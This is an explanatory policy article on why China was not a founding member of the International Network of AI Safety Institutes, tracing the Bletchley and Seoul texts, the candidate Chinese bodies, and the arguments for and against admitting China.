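# China's absence from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes

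## What the network is and which agreements China signed

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is a group of government bodies that test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and study their risks. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. China was not among them. A year earlier, at the first AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England, China had joined 27 other countries and the European Union in resolving to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety" (*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, UK government, 2023). The International Network has since changed its name, but its membership is the same.

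### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), published by the Washington think tank CSIS shortly before the network's launch, describes the institutes' work as doing basic research, testing models with the companies that build them, and writing guidance for industry and the public sector. Governments wanted their own technical staff who could judge, without a financial interest in the answer, whether a new model endangered the public or national security. The UK and the United States announced the first two institutes at the Bletchley summit. Japan, Singapore and the EU's AI Office followed in early 2024, and Canada and South Korea then announced plans for theirs.

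CSIS compared the institutes with the US road-safety agency that crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings, but the institutes started with less authority than that comparison suggests. In 2024 the US institute relied on "commitments" from the leading developers to cooperate on tests, and companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were still asking Congress to authorise the institute in law.

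An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. In the simplest kind, the tester gives a model a fixed set of questions and a program, often a second language model, marks the answers. Other evaluations take more work. Testers may attack a model's safeguards to see whether it will give help it is supposed to refuse. They may also give the model software tools and a long task to finish, or compare people who have the model's help with people who have only internet search, to measure how much the model adds.

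Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so an institute in any country can test it without asking the developer. Other models run only on the developer's own systems. To examine one of these before its public release, a government needs the developer to grant it pre-deployment access. Joining a network of institutes does not by itself bring that access, which matters when assessing what China loses by being outside.

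### From Bletchley to San Francisco

Five texts lead from the Bletchley summit to the launch. China agreed to the first of them and to none of the others.

| Text | Date | Governments behind it | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes |
| Chair's statement on safety testing, Bletchley | 2 November 2023 | 10 countries and the EU | No |
| Seoul Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | The same 10 countries and the EU | No |
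| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | No, though it attended |
| Network's mission statement | 21 November 2024 | 9 countries and the EU | No |

To say that China "signed" the Bletchley Declaration is shorthand, but there is no real doubt that it accepted the text. The Declaration ends with a list of the countries represented, and the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that the attending countries agreed to it on 1 November. *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, a Reuters report by James and Suleiman (2023), names the United States and China among them.

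The Bletchley Declaration, which China signed, is fairly specific about risks but vague about institutions. The signatories said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology, and "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies, including tools for safety testing and public-sector capability. China therefore endorsed, at least in principle, the kind of work that the institutes do.

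The sentence about an inclusive network is a weaker basis for claiming a seat. The research network it describes "encompasses and complements" other multilateral, bilateral or plurilateral collaboration (plurilateral means among a limited group of countries). A small club of testing bodies fits that wording. But the same governments also resolved to broaden their cooperation to further countries, and leaving out one of the original parties is hard to reconcile with that promise.

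The network grew more directly out of a second Bletchley text, issued the next day after a session on testing in which China did not take part. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), leaders from ten countries and the EU met with ten companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The governments planned to invest in their own capacity to test models, work towards shared methods and share results where safe. They would collaborate with "other governments with aligned interests and relevant capabilities", which is much narrower than the Declaration's language of inclusion. The UK presented its new AI Safety Institute as its contribution to this effort.

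Six months later, at the AI Seoul Summit, the same group (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK, the United States and the EU) adopted the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published. The statement cites the testing session at Bletchley and announces an ambition to build "an international network among key partners". The signatories wrote that cooperation might involve sharing information about models and their risks, monitoring incidents, creating evaluations and datasets together, and promoting good research security. In a press release that day, the UK government described the agreement as a commitment to launch a network of publicly backed institutions similar to its own.

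China's absence from the ministerial statement of 22 May is more telling, because so many other countries joined it. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists 27 countries and the EU, including India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only Brazil, China and Ireland are missing. The ministers affirmed a "unique role" for AI safety institutes in international cooperation, and planned to use them to share evaluation datasets and write testing guidelines. They also agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, such as a model meaningfully helping someone make a biological weapon.

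The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists Chinese officials, academics, civil society and companies as attending the Seoul summit in person, and describes China as having engaged in the discussions on safety. The regulatory news service MLex reported in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) that China was present at the ministerial meetings but was not part of the agreements. At least one Chinese company was among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. These are voluntary promises to publish plans for measuring and managing risk, and they do not bind the companies' governments.

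The list of members changed between Seoul and San Francisco. Germany and Italy had signed the Statement of Intent, the network's founding document, and CSIS counted them as potential members. But they were not included when US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and secretary of state Antony Blinken announced in September 2024 that Kenya would be the final member at that stage. Kenya had joined the ministerial statement but not the Statement of Intent. Since a country could become a member without signing the Statement of Intent, China's missing signature cannot on its own explain its exclusion.

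### What the mission statement contains

The ten founders set out their purpose in a mission statement of about a page. In it the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes its members as technical organisations and itself as a forum for expertise from around the world. It set four priorities:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, with members sharing the most relevant results;
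- common best practices for testing, which may include joint testing exercises and sharing the results of national evaluations;
- shared approaches to matters such as how to interpret a test;
- inclusion, meaning the sharing of information and technical tools with countries in all regions and at all levels of development.

The members use the verbs "intend", "plan" and "hope", and they qualify each of the four with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The text does not oblige members to run tests, share results or act on findings. It contains no criteria for new members, application procedure or voting rule, and it creates no permanent secretariat. The U.S. Department of Commerce's fact sheet on the launch named the US institute as the first chair and left governance, structure and meeting frequency for members to discuss in San Francisco.

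No published rule bars China from the network, but there is also no procedure for applying. Admission would presumably depend on whether the existing members, above all the United States, wanted China to join. The fourth priority gives them a reason to engage with outsiders, and they did so from the first day. The US Commerce Department expected scientists from non-member governments at the San Francisco meeting, along with companies, academics and civil society groups. But the members can share tools with a country without admitting it to the network.

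At the launch, the United States, Australia, South Korea and several private funders pledged more than $11 million for research on the risks of synthetic content, such as AI-generated images used for fraud or abuse. The money came from their separate budgets, not a common fund. The members also published lessons from their first joint testing exercise, on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B, and agreed that risk assessments should be transparent and reproducible, among other things.

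### The network since its launch

In 2025 the US and UK institutes, and then the network itself, dropped the word "safety" from their names. The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described as a pivot away from safety. The British body became the AI Security Institute. In December 2025 the network's members met in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The UK became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* described that role as helping to shape rigorous methods of measurement, and listed the same ten members.

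The US government has framed its part in the network in quite political terms, even though the new name seems to make the network easier for an outsider to join, since measurement is a less political subject than safety. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI takes part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". That sentence does not name China, but it is hard to read as an invitation to join.

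That announcement, made on 13 February 2026, accompanied the members' first statement of what they agree on about testing. The UK institute published it as *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Most of it is sound laboratory practice: deciding what a test is for before running it, reporting methods so that others can repeat the work, estimating uncertainty, and checking whether a model's safeguards hold in other languages. The members left five questions open. One bears directly on widening the membership, because it concerns how much testers should share when describing a method openly could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. The network planned to meet next at the India AI Impact Summit.

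In July 2026 the members met in Seoul, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning, and completed their first guidance document. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated evaluations of language models and is written for third-party evaluators, who are independent of the developer. Under the guidance, evaluators first state the purpose of the test, then define the ability it should measure, and then choose questions that measure that ability and are neither too easy nor too hard. They next set the protocol. Scoring should always be the same for every model being compared, but prompts and settings can differ, because a prompt that suits one model may make another look weaker than it is.

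This is the problem of elicitation, the techniques a tester uses to draw out a model's full capabilities. Poor elicitation can lead a government to think a dangerous model is harmless. The guidance also warns of the opposite error, tuning the method so closely to the test that the result misleads. Evaluators who adjust their prompts between runs should record each change and its effect.

The guidance does not cover attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools), studies of how much a model helps a human user, or the design of new evaluations. It also omits the interpretation of results, which was one of the network's original priorities. So far the network has published its least sensitive knowledge, which anyone can read, including in China. China misses whatever members exchange in private. A companion piece by the Canadian institute, which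 the UK institute summarised in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), argued for as much transparency as possible while withholding sensitive datasets on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, along with methods for defeating safeguards.

That July statement by the UK's AISI again lists the ten founders and names AI agents as the next subject for shared guidance. The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (24 July 2026) presents the guidance to organisations that assess models for governments and businesses.

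The network has since gained some political backing from outside its membership. On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published. They named the network among the existing groups that can make tests of AI models easier to compare and open the methods and results to more parts of the world. They also promised to publish the non-sensitive findings of their own evaluations in a standard format. Canada, France, Japan and the UK were already members of the network. The other governments that signed were Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Signing the declaration did not make anyone a member of the network. Neither China nor any Chinese company signed, but neither did the US government, although Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did.

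## Why China was not a founding member

Neither the ten founders nor the Chinese government has explained China's absence, and no known public document gives the reason. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), published eleven weeks after the San Francisco launch by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, says the back story "remains unclear". It reports observers' private guesses. China may not have got round to creating an institute, because of bureaucratic friction or a lack of precedent. The organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners. Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. Beijing may also have held back because it prefers to deal with AI through the United Nations.

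If China was left out because it had no AI safety institute, it could fix that itself by creating one. If the members wanted to keep the group like-minded, only they could reverse that decision. If Beijing never wanted a seat, an invitation would achieve little.

### Whether China had a body to send

In 2024 several Chinese bodies were doing the kind of work that AI safety institutes do, but the government had not designated any of them as its national institute. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a review of public sources by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, identifies five government-linked organisations as the most promising partners for foreign institutes.

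Two of the five institutions tested AI models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its staff use a platform called Fangsheng to check models for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". One of the platform's benchmarks apparently also checks a model's answers for "appeals for rights", which relates to worries about AI escaping human control. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is a government-backed research institution whose main purpose is to support the Chinese AI industry. Its researchers built OpenCompass, a widely used evaluation platform, and SALAD-Bench, a set of safety tests that includes requests for help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The US and UK institutes test for similar risks.

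The other three were stronger on standards or on foreign contacts. TC260, a committee of the national standards body, wrote a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, including the loss of human control over advanced systems. It also wrote a technical standard for testing what generative models produce. An early draft of that standard mentioned "long-term risks" such as deception by AI and the production of biological weapons, but the first draft of the national standard based on it did not. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance ran conferences for Chinese and foreign experts. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence was closely involved in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings at which mostly Chinese and Western scientists signed joint warnings about AI risks.

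Two newer organisations had names similar to those of the foreign institutes. One launched in Shanghai in July 2024, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance followed in September. Elmgren and Guest's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk in the week of the San Francisco meeting, describes the two as competing for promotion to national status. The Beijing institute had shortened its name to "Beijing-AISI". It had no national mandate, but in October 2024, a month before the network's launch, it hosted a meeting with the UK institute, one of the network's leading members.

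Another body, the Cyberspace Administration of China, held much of the power to regulate AI in the country. It is also China's internet censor, and Elmgren and Guest thought it much less suited to international work.

A foreign government looking for China's representative would therefore have had to choose among half a dozen candidates. DigiChina's analysts concluded that the lack of an institute "at least in part" kept China from formally joining the technical discussions. This is plausible as a practical obstacle, but hard to accept as the main reason given the network's membership.

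The founders did not require members to have an AI safety institute. Their mission statement also covers "government mandated offices", and in the Seoul Statement of Intent the signatories commend "public and/or government-backed institutions". Those descriptions would fit CAICT or the Shanghai laboratory. The members' arrangements varied. Singapore's institute was part of a university centre, and South Korea's was in a government-funded research organisation. The EU sent its AI Office, a regulator that does almost no research. Just before the launch, CSIS reported that France had an evaluation programme but had not yet named it as its institute, and that Kenya and Australia had not made clear whether they would set one up.

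| Government | Signed the Seoul Statement of Intent | National institute in November 2024 | Position at the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | None | Member |
| France | Yes | Evaluation programme, not yet named an institute | Member |
| Kenya | No | None | Member |
| Germany | Yes | None announced | Represented through the EU |
| Italy | Yes | None announced | Represented through the EU |
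| China | No | Several relevant bodies, none designated | Not a member |

Kenya is the most useful comparison because, like China, it had not signed the Statement of Intent and had no institute, yet it became a founding member. Technical capacity does not explain the difference, since China would have been well ahead of Kenya. CSIS expected Kenya to contribute in "more specialized ways" while the mature institutes carried greater responsibility. Signing the statement did not guarantee a separate seat either, since Germany and Italy had signed and only the EU delegation represented them.

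Choosing a representative was harder for China than for Kenya, which presumably had no rival institutes competing for the role. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to explain why China eventually presented a coalition, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in February 2025. One reason was that a coalition spared the government from having to "pick winners" among its own institutions. This suggests that choosing a representative was a real problem. But Beijing would have had to solve it after receiving an invitation, so it does not explain why the organisers would not send one.

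The timing is stronger evidence against this explanation. The eleven signatories of the Statement of Intent had already attended the Bletchley testing session in November 2023, according to the UK government's list of participants. Only the UK and the United States had announced institutes by then, so something other than the lack of an institute must have distinguished China from Canada or Japan.

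### What the organisers said about like-minded partners

British ministers were fairly open about the principle. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told Bloomberg TV that like-minded countries would work together in some sessions, "so it might not be appropriate for China to join". The next day the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an agreement on testing new models with "like-minded governments and AI companies". Reuters reported that he was asked at his press conference why he had not invited China to discuss testing. Sunak defended China's partial invitation as part of Britain's policy of engaging with Beijing where possible while guarding against the risks. He did not suggest that China had turned the session down.

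Britain probably did not shut China out of the second day altogether, although that is the usual account. On 3 November the Chinese science ministry said that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended the high-level meeting the day before. He was not on Britain's list of participants or in the official group photograph. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) gives several possible reasons for his omission, including Dowden's remark, China's failure to back the testing agreement, and protocol, since Wu was junior to the others present. The ministry would not tell Reuters why China had not agreed to the testing proposal.

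If Wu was in the room, Britain may have shown him the text and left China off the list when he did not accept it, or it may have let him sit in on a meeting whose agreement was never open to China. Neither government has clarified which happened. China seems unlikely to have objected to testing itself, because Wu called for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" in his speech at the summit, according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023).

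According to the UK government's summary of the summit, many participants agreed that the risks required them to look beyond traditional groupings and work with those who might have different views. But only "a number of countries" agreed to the plan for governments to test models before release.

CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing written after the May 2024 event, notes that the organisers followed the Bletchley invitation list and again invited China only to the ministerial meeting. China was therefore not invited to the leaders' virtual session the day before, where, as Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs confirms, leaders issued the Statement of Intent. Michigan Public's *World leaders seek unity on AI at virtual summit* (2024), an Associated Press report, gives the South Korean presidential office's guest list for that session: the leaders of the G7 countries, Australia and Singapore,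 along with the EU, the UN and several companies. Together with South Korea, the host, the governments on that list are the eleven that signed the statement.

In the same report, however, the presidential office said that China "doesn't plan to participate" in the virtual summit, which suggests that China chose not to attend. This may have been the host's polite way of saying that it had not invited China. Japan's foreign ministry noted that Australia took part only in the outcome document, so the organisers could have sought China's signature without its attendance if they had wanted it.

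The best official evidence is an interview that Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, gave to NPR (2024) the day after the Statement of Intent. Her department led the creation of the network. When the interviewer asked how effective the network's guardrails could be without China and its allies, Raimondo replied that the United States ultimately wanted as many countries as possible to take part. "We are beginning with our like-minded countries," she said, and added that "we've got work to do with China". Earlier, she had described like-minded countries as those "that believe in democracy, that oppose civil rights abuses".

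A short radio interview is limited evidence, but when asked directly about China, the minister in charge gave like-mindedness as the starting principle. She did not mention a missing institute or a Chinese refusal, although either would have been an easy answer.

By September 2024 Raimondo seemed to leave some room for Chinese scientists. Another Associated Press report, *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco* (ABC News), noted that China was not part of the network and quoted her as saying that officials were still working out "who else might come in terms of scientists". She did not name China there, but Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, took the remark as a hint that she would invite Chinese scientists, and Elmgren and Guest read it similarly. DigiChina's analysts report that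 individuals from Chinese institutions doing safety work joined some of the San Francisco meetings, though China was not a formal member.

The US government therefore seems to have objected much more to the Chinese state being a member than to Chinese scientists attending. It was also willing to discuss AI with Beijing separately. American and Chinese officials had held their first high-level talks on AI in Geneva earlier in May 2024, and in both interviews Raimondo named nuclear weapons and bioterrorism as areas where the two countries might agree.

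Formally inviting China would have been politically difficult for the United States. TIME reported that Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer, in recorded remarks played at the San Francisco meeting, stressed that the Chinese Communist Party must not get to "write the rules of the road". Schumer did not choose the network's members, but the administration would have needed Congress to authorise and fund the US institute.

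This explanation has two weaknesses. First, 19 of the 28 countries at Bletchley, including India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had no seat of their own. An organiser who wanted a small group would have left out many governments without having anything against them. This argument is less convincing for China because of its weight in AI, though Adan and colleagues point out that the United Arab Emirates, which also has developers close to the frontier, was left out too. Second, "like-minded" is a loose term. The founders published no test that Kenya passed and others failed, so the label may partly describe the group after the fact.

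### Whether Beijing held back

Two Chinese writers, Li and Li (2024), offered a version of this explanation in *Can't leave China out of AI*, an opinion article that China Daily's global edition published two weeks before the launch. They argued that China's absence from the network reflected an "intention to distance itself" from Western-centred efforts to set global norms, not indifference to AI safety. They cited the Shanghai Declaration of July 2024, which supports the UN as the main platform for governing AI, and a China-led UN General Assembly resolution that more than 140 countries supported.

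Li Xuan and Li Xing are academics, and the newspaper noted that their views were not necessarily its own. Their argument is also inconsistent. They present the absence as China's choice, but the headline and final sentence are demands that others stop excluding China, and there would be little reason to demand that if China had chosen to stay away.

China's conduct does not fit a firm preference for the UN either. It sent delegations to the Bletchley and Seoul summits, neither of which was a UN event. Elmgren and Guest conclude from this that, although Beijing calls for UN leadership, it has shown "a clear preference" for remaining part of small Western-led gatherings. Singer and colleagues likewise take the creation of CnAISDA as a sign that China was ready to discuss frontier AI outside the UN, and they think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in global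 discussions.

That evidence dates from 2025, and Chinese officials could have changed their minds after watching the network meet without them. But there are signs that preparations began earlier. DigiChina's analysts found a website with the same Chinese name as CnAISDA that the Internet Archive first captured in September 2024, two months before the network's launch, though they could not establish who was behind it. They also report that in late October and early November several AI policy experts in Beijing said China's equivalent of an institute had not yet been announced, which suggests that the experts expected one.

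If China was preparing an institute, fear of a public refusal might explain why it did not appear in time. Elmgren and Guest reason that China would have had to create an institute on a Western model to join a Western-led network, and would have looked foolish if the network then rejected it. The more Beijing believed that the United States could block its entry, the less reason it had to create the institute at all. Copying a Western model was also awkward for a government that wants to lead on AI governance. Elmgren and Guest note that some people saw the institutes as an Anglo-American invention, to the point that even Japan's had taken an English name.

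No Chinese official is on record as fearing refusal, though an official would be unlikely to admit it. In July 2024 two of China's best-known computer scientists, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, publicly urged China to set up an AI safety institute so that it could take part in the network. The government had not done so by November. Fear of refusal could explain the delay, but so could the rivalry between Beijing and Shanghai or the ordinary slowness of a large bureaucracy.

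China attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul on 22 May but did not endorse the ministers' statement. People who believe that China declined to join the network usually point to this, and the consultancy Trivium China headlined its note on the event *China holds back at Seoul AI summit* (2024). China may well have held back from that statement, but it was a broad text and not the one that founded the network.

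Commentators have sometimes conflated the two texts. Elmgren and Guest write that Chinese representatives at Seoul did not sign "the joint statement for countries in attendance", and then quote the line about a network "among key partners". That line comes from the Statement of Intent that leaders adopted the previous day, at a session China did not attend. Li and Li also attribute the agreement to the summit as a whole and say that China did not sign it. When the two texts are read separately, nothing that happened at Seoul shows that China turned down a place in the network.

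### Not invited, not eligible, or did not ask

Saying that China was "excluded" can leave unclear which of these happened. China was ineligible only if it failed to meet a membership standard, and the founders had published none. Just before the launch, Adan and colleagues saw the network more as a gathering of separate bodies than as a body in its own right. Being "like-minded" was at most an informal standard, judged only by the existing members, so in practice failing it was the same as not being invited.

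The view that the organisers did not invite China has much better support. Elmgren and Guest state it outright for the San Francisco meeting, CSIS states it for the leaders' session at Seoul, and Raimondo's answers are consistent with both. But the two direct statements come from outside researchers, and few people have written on the question. Guest co-wrote the ChinaTalk article, the review of Chinese counterparts, the paper on the network's key questions and the later study of CnAISDA, so agreement among those four publications is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be.

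There is no public record of China asking to join. This is only weak evidence that it didn't ask, because there was no application procedure and a Chinese diplomat could have raised the idea privately with American or British officials.

Several kinds of document would help to settle the matter:

- the invitation lists for the leaders' session at Seoul and for San Francisco. If Beijing was on either list, the organisers' preference for like-minded partners could no longer carry most of the explanation;
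- the American or Chinese records of the Geneva talks, which took place shortly before the Seoul summit and at which either side could have raised the planned network;
- the US government's reasons for adding Kenya. A requirement that each government name a responsible office would make China's missing institute matter more;
- the date on which Chinese officials approved CnAISDA, and any sign that they waited to see whom the Americans would invite.

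Accounts from participants would also be valuable, above all from Wu, who could say whether Britain offered him the testing agreement at Bletchley.

On the evidence available now, the organisers' choice of partners explains most of China's absence. The UK, the United States and their partners formed a like-minded group for testing in November 2023, before most of them had institutes. The group that met in San Francisco was largely the same, with Kenya added and Germany and Italy represented by the EU. China's lack of a designated institute was a secondary cause, and may have resulted partly from the organisers' choice. As long as Beijing expected a refusal, it had less reason to settle the rivalry among its own institutions and name one of them. The lack of an institute also meant that the Americans never had to refuse China in public. The explanation with the least support is that China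 preferred to work through the UN, since it kept attending meetings outside the UN.

Later events are consistent with this ordering. China has had CnAISDA, which describes itself as the country's representative in dealings with foreign institutes, since February 2025, but the network still had the same ten members in July 2026. Creating a counterpart was evidently not enough to get China in, although CnAISDA may never have asked to join.

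## The case for keeping China out

The founders never explained why they left China out, but others have argued openly for excluding it since before the network existed. In autumn 2023, while the British government was deciding whether to invite China to the Bletchley summit, the EU, the United States and Japan reportedly objected. Air Street Press, the publication of a venture capital firm, also opposed an invitation in a commentary written before the summit. It argued that China regulates AI mainly for political control and has a record of trying to subvert international bodies, and that democracies should first agree among themselves at a forum for like-minded countries.

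American politicians have since made harsher statements about Chinese AI, though they rarely mention the network. In November 2026 the chairmen of two House committees compared Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE equipment, which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. In the foreword to a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), they warned that American companies increasingly use AI whose developers "answer to Beijing". President Trump told CBS News the same month that "China has no guardrails", except that "whatever President Xi says goes". *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (Khaleej Times, 2026), the AFP article that quotes him, adds that Beijing does have complex rules on how AI is used.

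Applied to the network, these objections and those of security analysts amount to four arguments against giving China a seat.

### Testing knowledge helps attackers and rivals

Testers often have to get past a model's safeguards to measure its full capabilities. An attacker needs the same skills, and a rival developer can use them to improve its own models. Chinese institutions cannot refuse to give the state what they learn, so anything the members teach a Chinese partner may also reach China's army, intelligence services and AI companies.

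The claim that testing knowledge is sensitive is well supported. Adan and colleagues, who favour a limited role for China, list elicitation techniques among the things institutes may want to withhold from rivals. The tests also need protecting. CAISI found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in private tests than its developer's technical report suggested, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. If DeepSeek had seen those tests beforehand, it could have trained the model to pass them.

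The claim about the Chinese state is also hard to dispute. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work, and CAICT, one of the most likely Chinese partners, is part of a ministry. *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, by Colville, an analyst at the think tank ASPI, gives a recent example of state control over technical findings. The Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, published a list of software flaws found by its model GLM-5.3, all of which it said were already public. The list later disappeared from its website, and Z.ai now says it will publish such findings through state databases. Colville concludes that even a company that wants to disclose information can do so only if the government allows it.

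The best reply is that these concerns justify guarding particular knowledge, not refusing membership. Adan and colleagues suggest that institutes might share methods for evaluating national security risks only with partners that already exchange intelligence with them. That would presumably exclude Kenya, which is a member, as well as China. Much of the institutes' other knowledge is already public. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the Shanghai AI Laboratory has run its own risk tests on Inspect, the UK institute's evaluation software.

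This reply works for anything the members can write down and label, but less well for what people learn by working together, such as which approaches failed and what the other side is worried about.

### Companies and intelligence agencies would share less

The institutes rely on companies that voluntarily let them test unreleased models and on intelligence agencies that decide how much to tell them about threats. Many of these companies and agencies regard China as the main threat to their secrets. If a Chinese body joined the network, they would share less with all the members, and the loss would outweigh whatever China contributed.

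American companies openly distrust Chinese AI developers. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic formally accused three of them, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of copying its Claude models through distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, called illicit distillation "IP theft and industrial espionage", according to The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, also condemned the practice in July, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model.

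The US government is just as protective. In June 2026, the Commerce Department, citing national security, made Anthropic block foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most capable models, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*.

Good testing can also require more than ordinary access to a model. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes ran US models with some of their safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. A company would presumably be less willing to allow this if the results might reach Beijing.

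But Adan and colleagues describe this reluctance as a drawback of sharing results widely. Companies may agree to fewer tests if they expect more governments to see the results, whether or not China is one of them. Members can limit this problem by doing their most sensitive work in smaller groups, as the UK and the United States did when they tested Kimi K3 as a pair. Keeping China out of the network also does not prevent distillation. The House chairmen describe Chinese developers collecting outputs through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts, which requires no contact with a testing institute.

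The remaining argument is a prediction that companies would not trust the members to keep sensitive work separate. Nobody has tested it, but in 2026 it is probably true of at least some American companies.

### A small group can agree first

Methods for testing AI models are still unsettled. A few allies can agree on them sooner than a larger group that includes a rival, and once they publish a good method, outsiders can adopt it without having helped to write it. The members should therefore settle the methods among themselves and let China adopt them afterward.

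China has copied a good deal from outside without being a member of the network. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments closely modelled on those that developers made at the Seoul summit. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with test results. AI Frontiers reports that both the risks they studied and their methods had moved closer to American and British practice.

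The claim about speed is weaker. The ten members took 20 months to produce their first guidance document, and it covered only automated tests of language models. Admitting China might have slowed them further, but a small membership does not guarantee quick agreement.

Chinese developers have also adopted foreign methods more readily than foreign disclosure practices. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for 857 models released by nine large Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found results for 31 models (3.6%), only nine of which had them by the day of release, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). SemiAnalysis cautioned that companies may have run tests without publishing them. None of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them when AI Frontiers published its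 article in 2025, although compliance was patchy elsewhere too.

At a workshop held by the Centre for the Governance of AI before the Bletchley summit, participants argued that China would be more willing to take part in arrangements it believed it had helped design. Air Street Press reports this argument but rejects it. The evidence so far does not settle the question, because China has never helped write the network's methods.

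### Membership would give Beijing standing and ask little in return

The network's members have taken on no binding duties, but admitting China would suggest that the leading testing bodies accept it as a responsible partner. Opponents say China has joined other international bodies without changing its conduct, so they expect it would gain prestige from a seat and give up nothing.

Air Street Press cites the World Trade Organization (WTO) as a precedent, arguing that China still clearly violates many of the market-opening commitments it made to join in 2001. If so, even binding obligations did not make China act as other members wanted, and the network has no binding obligations. But the comparison is limited because WTO membership gave China better access to foreign markets, a large and lasting economic benefit. The network has nothing comparable to offer, so China would have less to gain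 by making promises it did not intend to keep.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, is a closer parallel because it also deals with technical methods. Air Street Press gives several examples of Chinese conduct there:

- China backed a former Huawei executive for secretary general in 2022.
- It used Huawei to promote a new internet protocol that would have let network operators see what people were sending and block it.
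- It made company delegates take their phones into the voting booth to prove how they had voted.
- It told delegates to obstruct the work of study groups until the others accepted Chinese proposals.

By Air Street Press's own account, many of these efforts failed because democracies joined together to block them, so the ITU's record also shows that other members can resist Chinese pressure from inside an organisation. Of these tactics, obstruction poses the greatest risk to the network. Its members have so far published what they agree on, and when a group works by consensus, one government can delay a text without winning a vote.

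Air Street Press also doubts that China would report problems honestly. It cites research by Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, on the Chinese Communist Party's habit of hiding bad news, and points to the four-month cover-up of the SARS outbreak in 2002. The objection is serious because joint testing is of little use if a member hides bad results.

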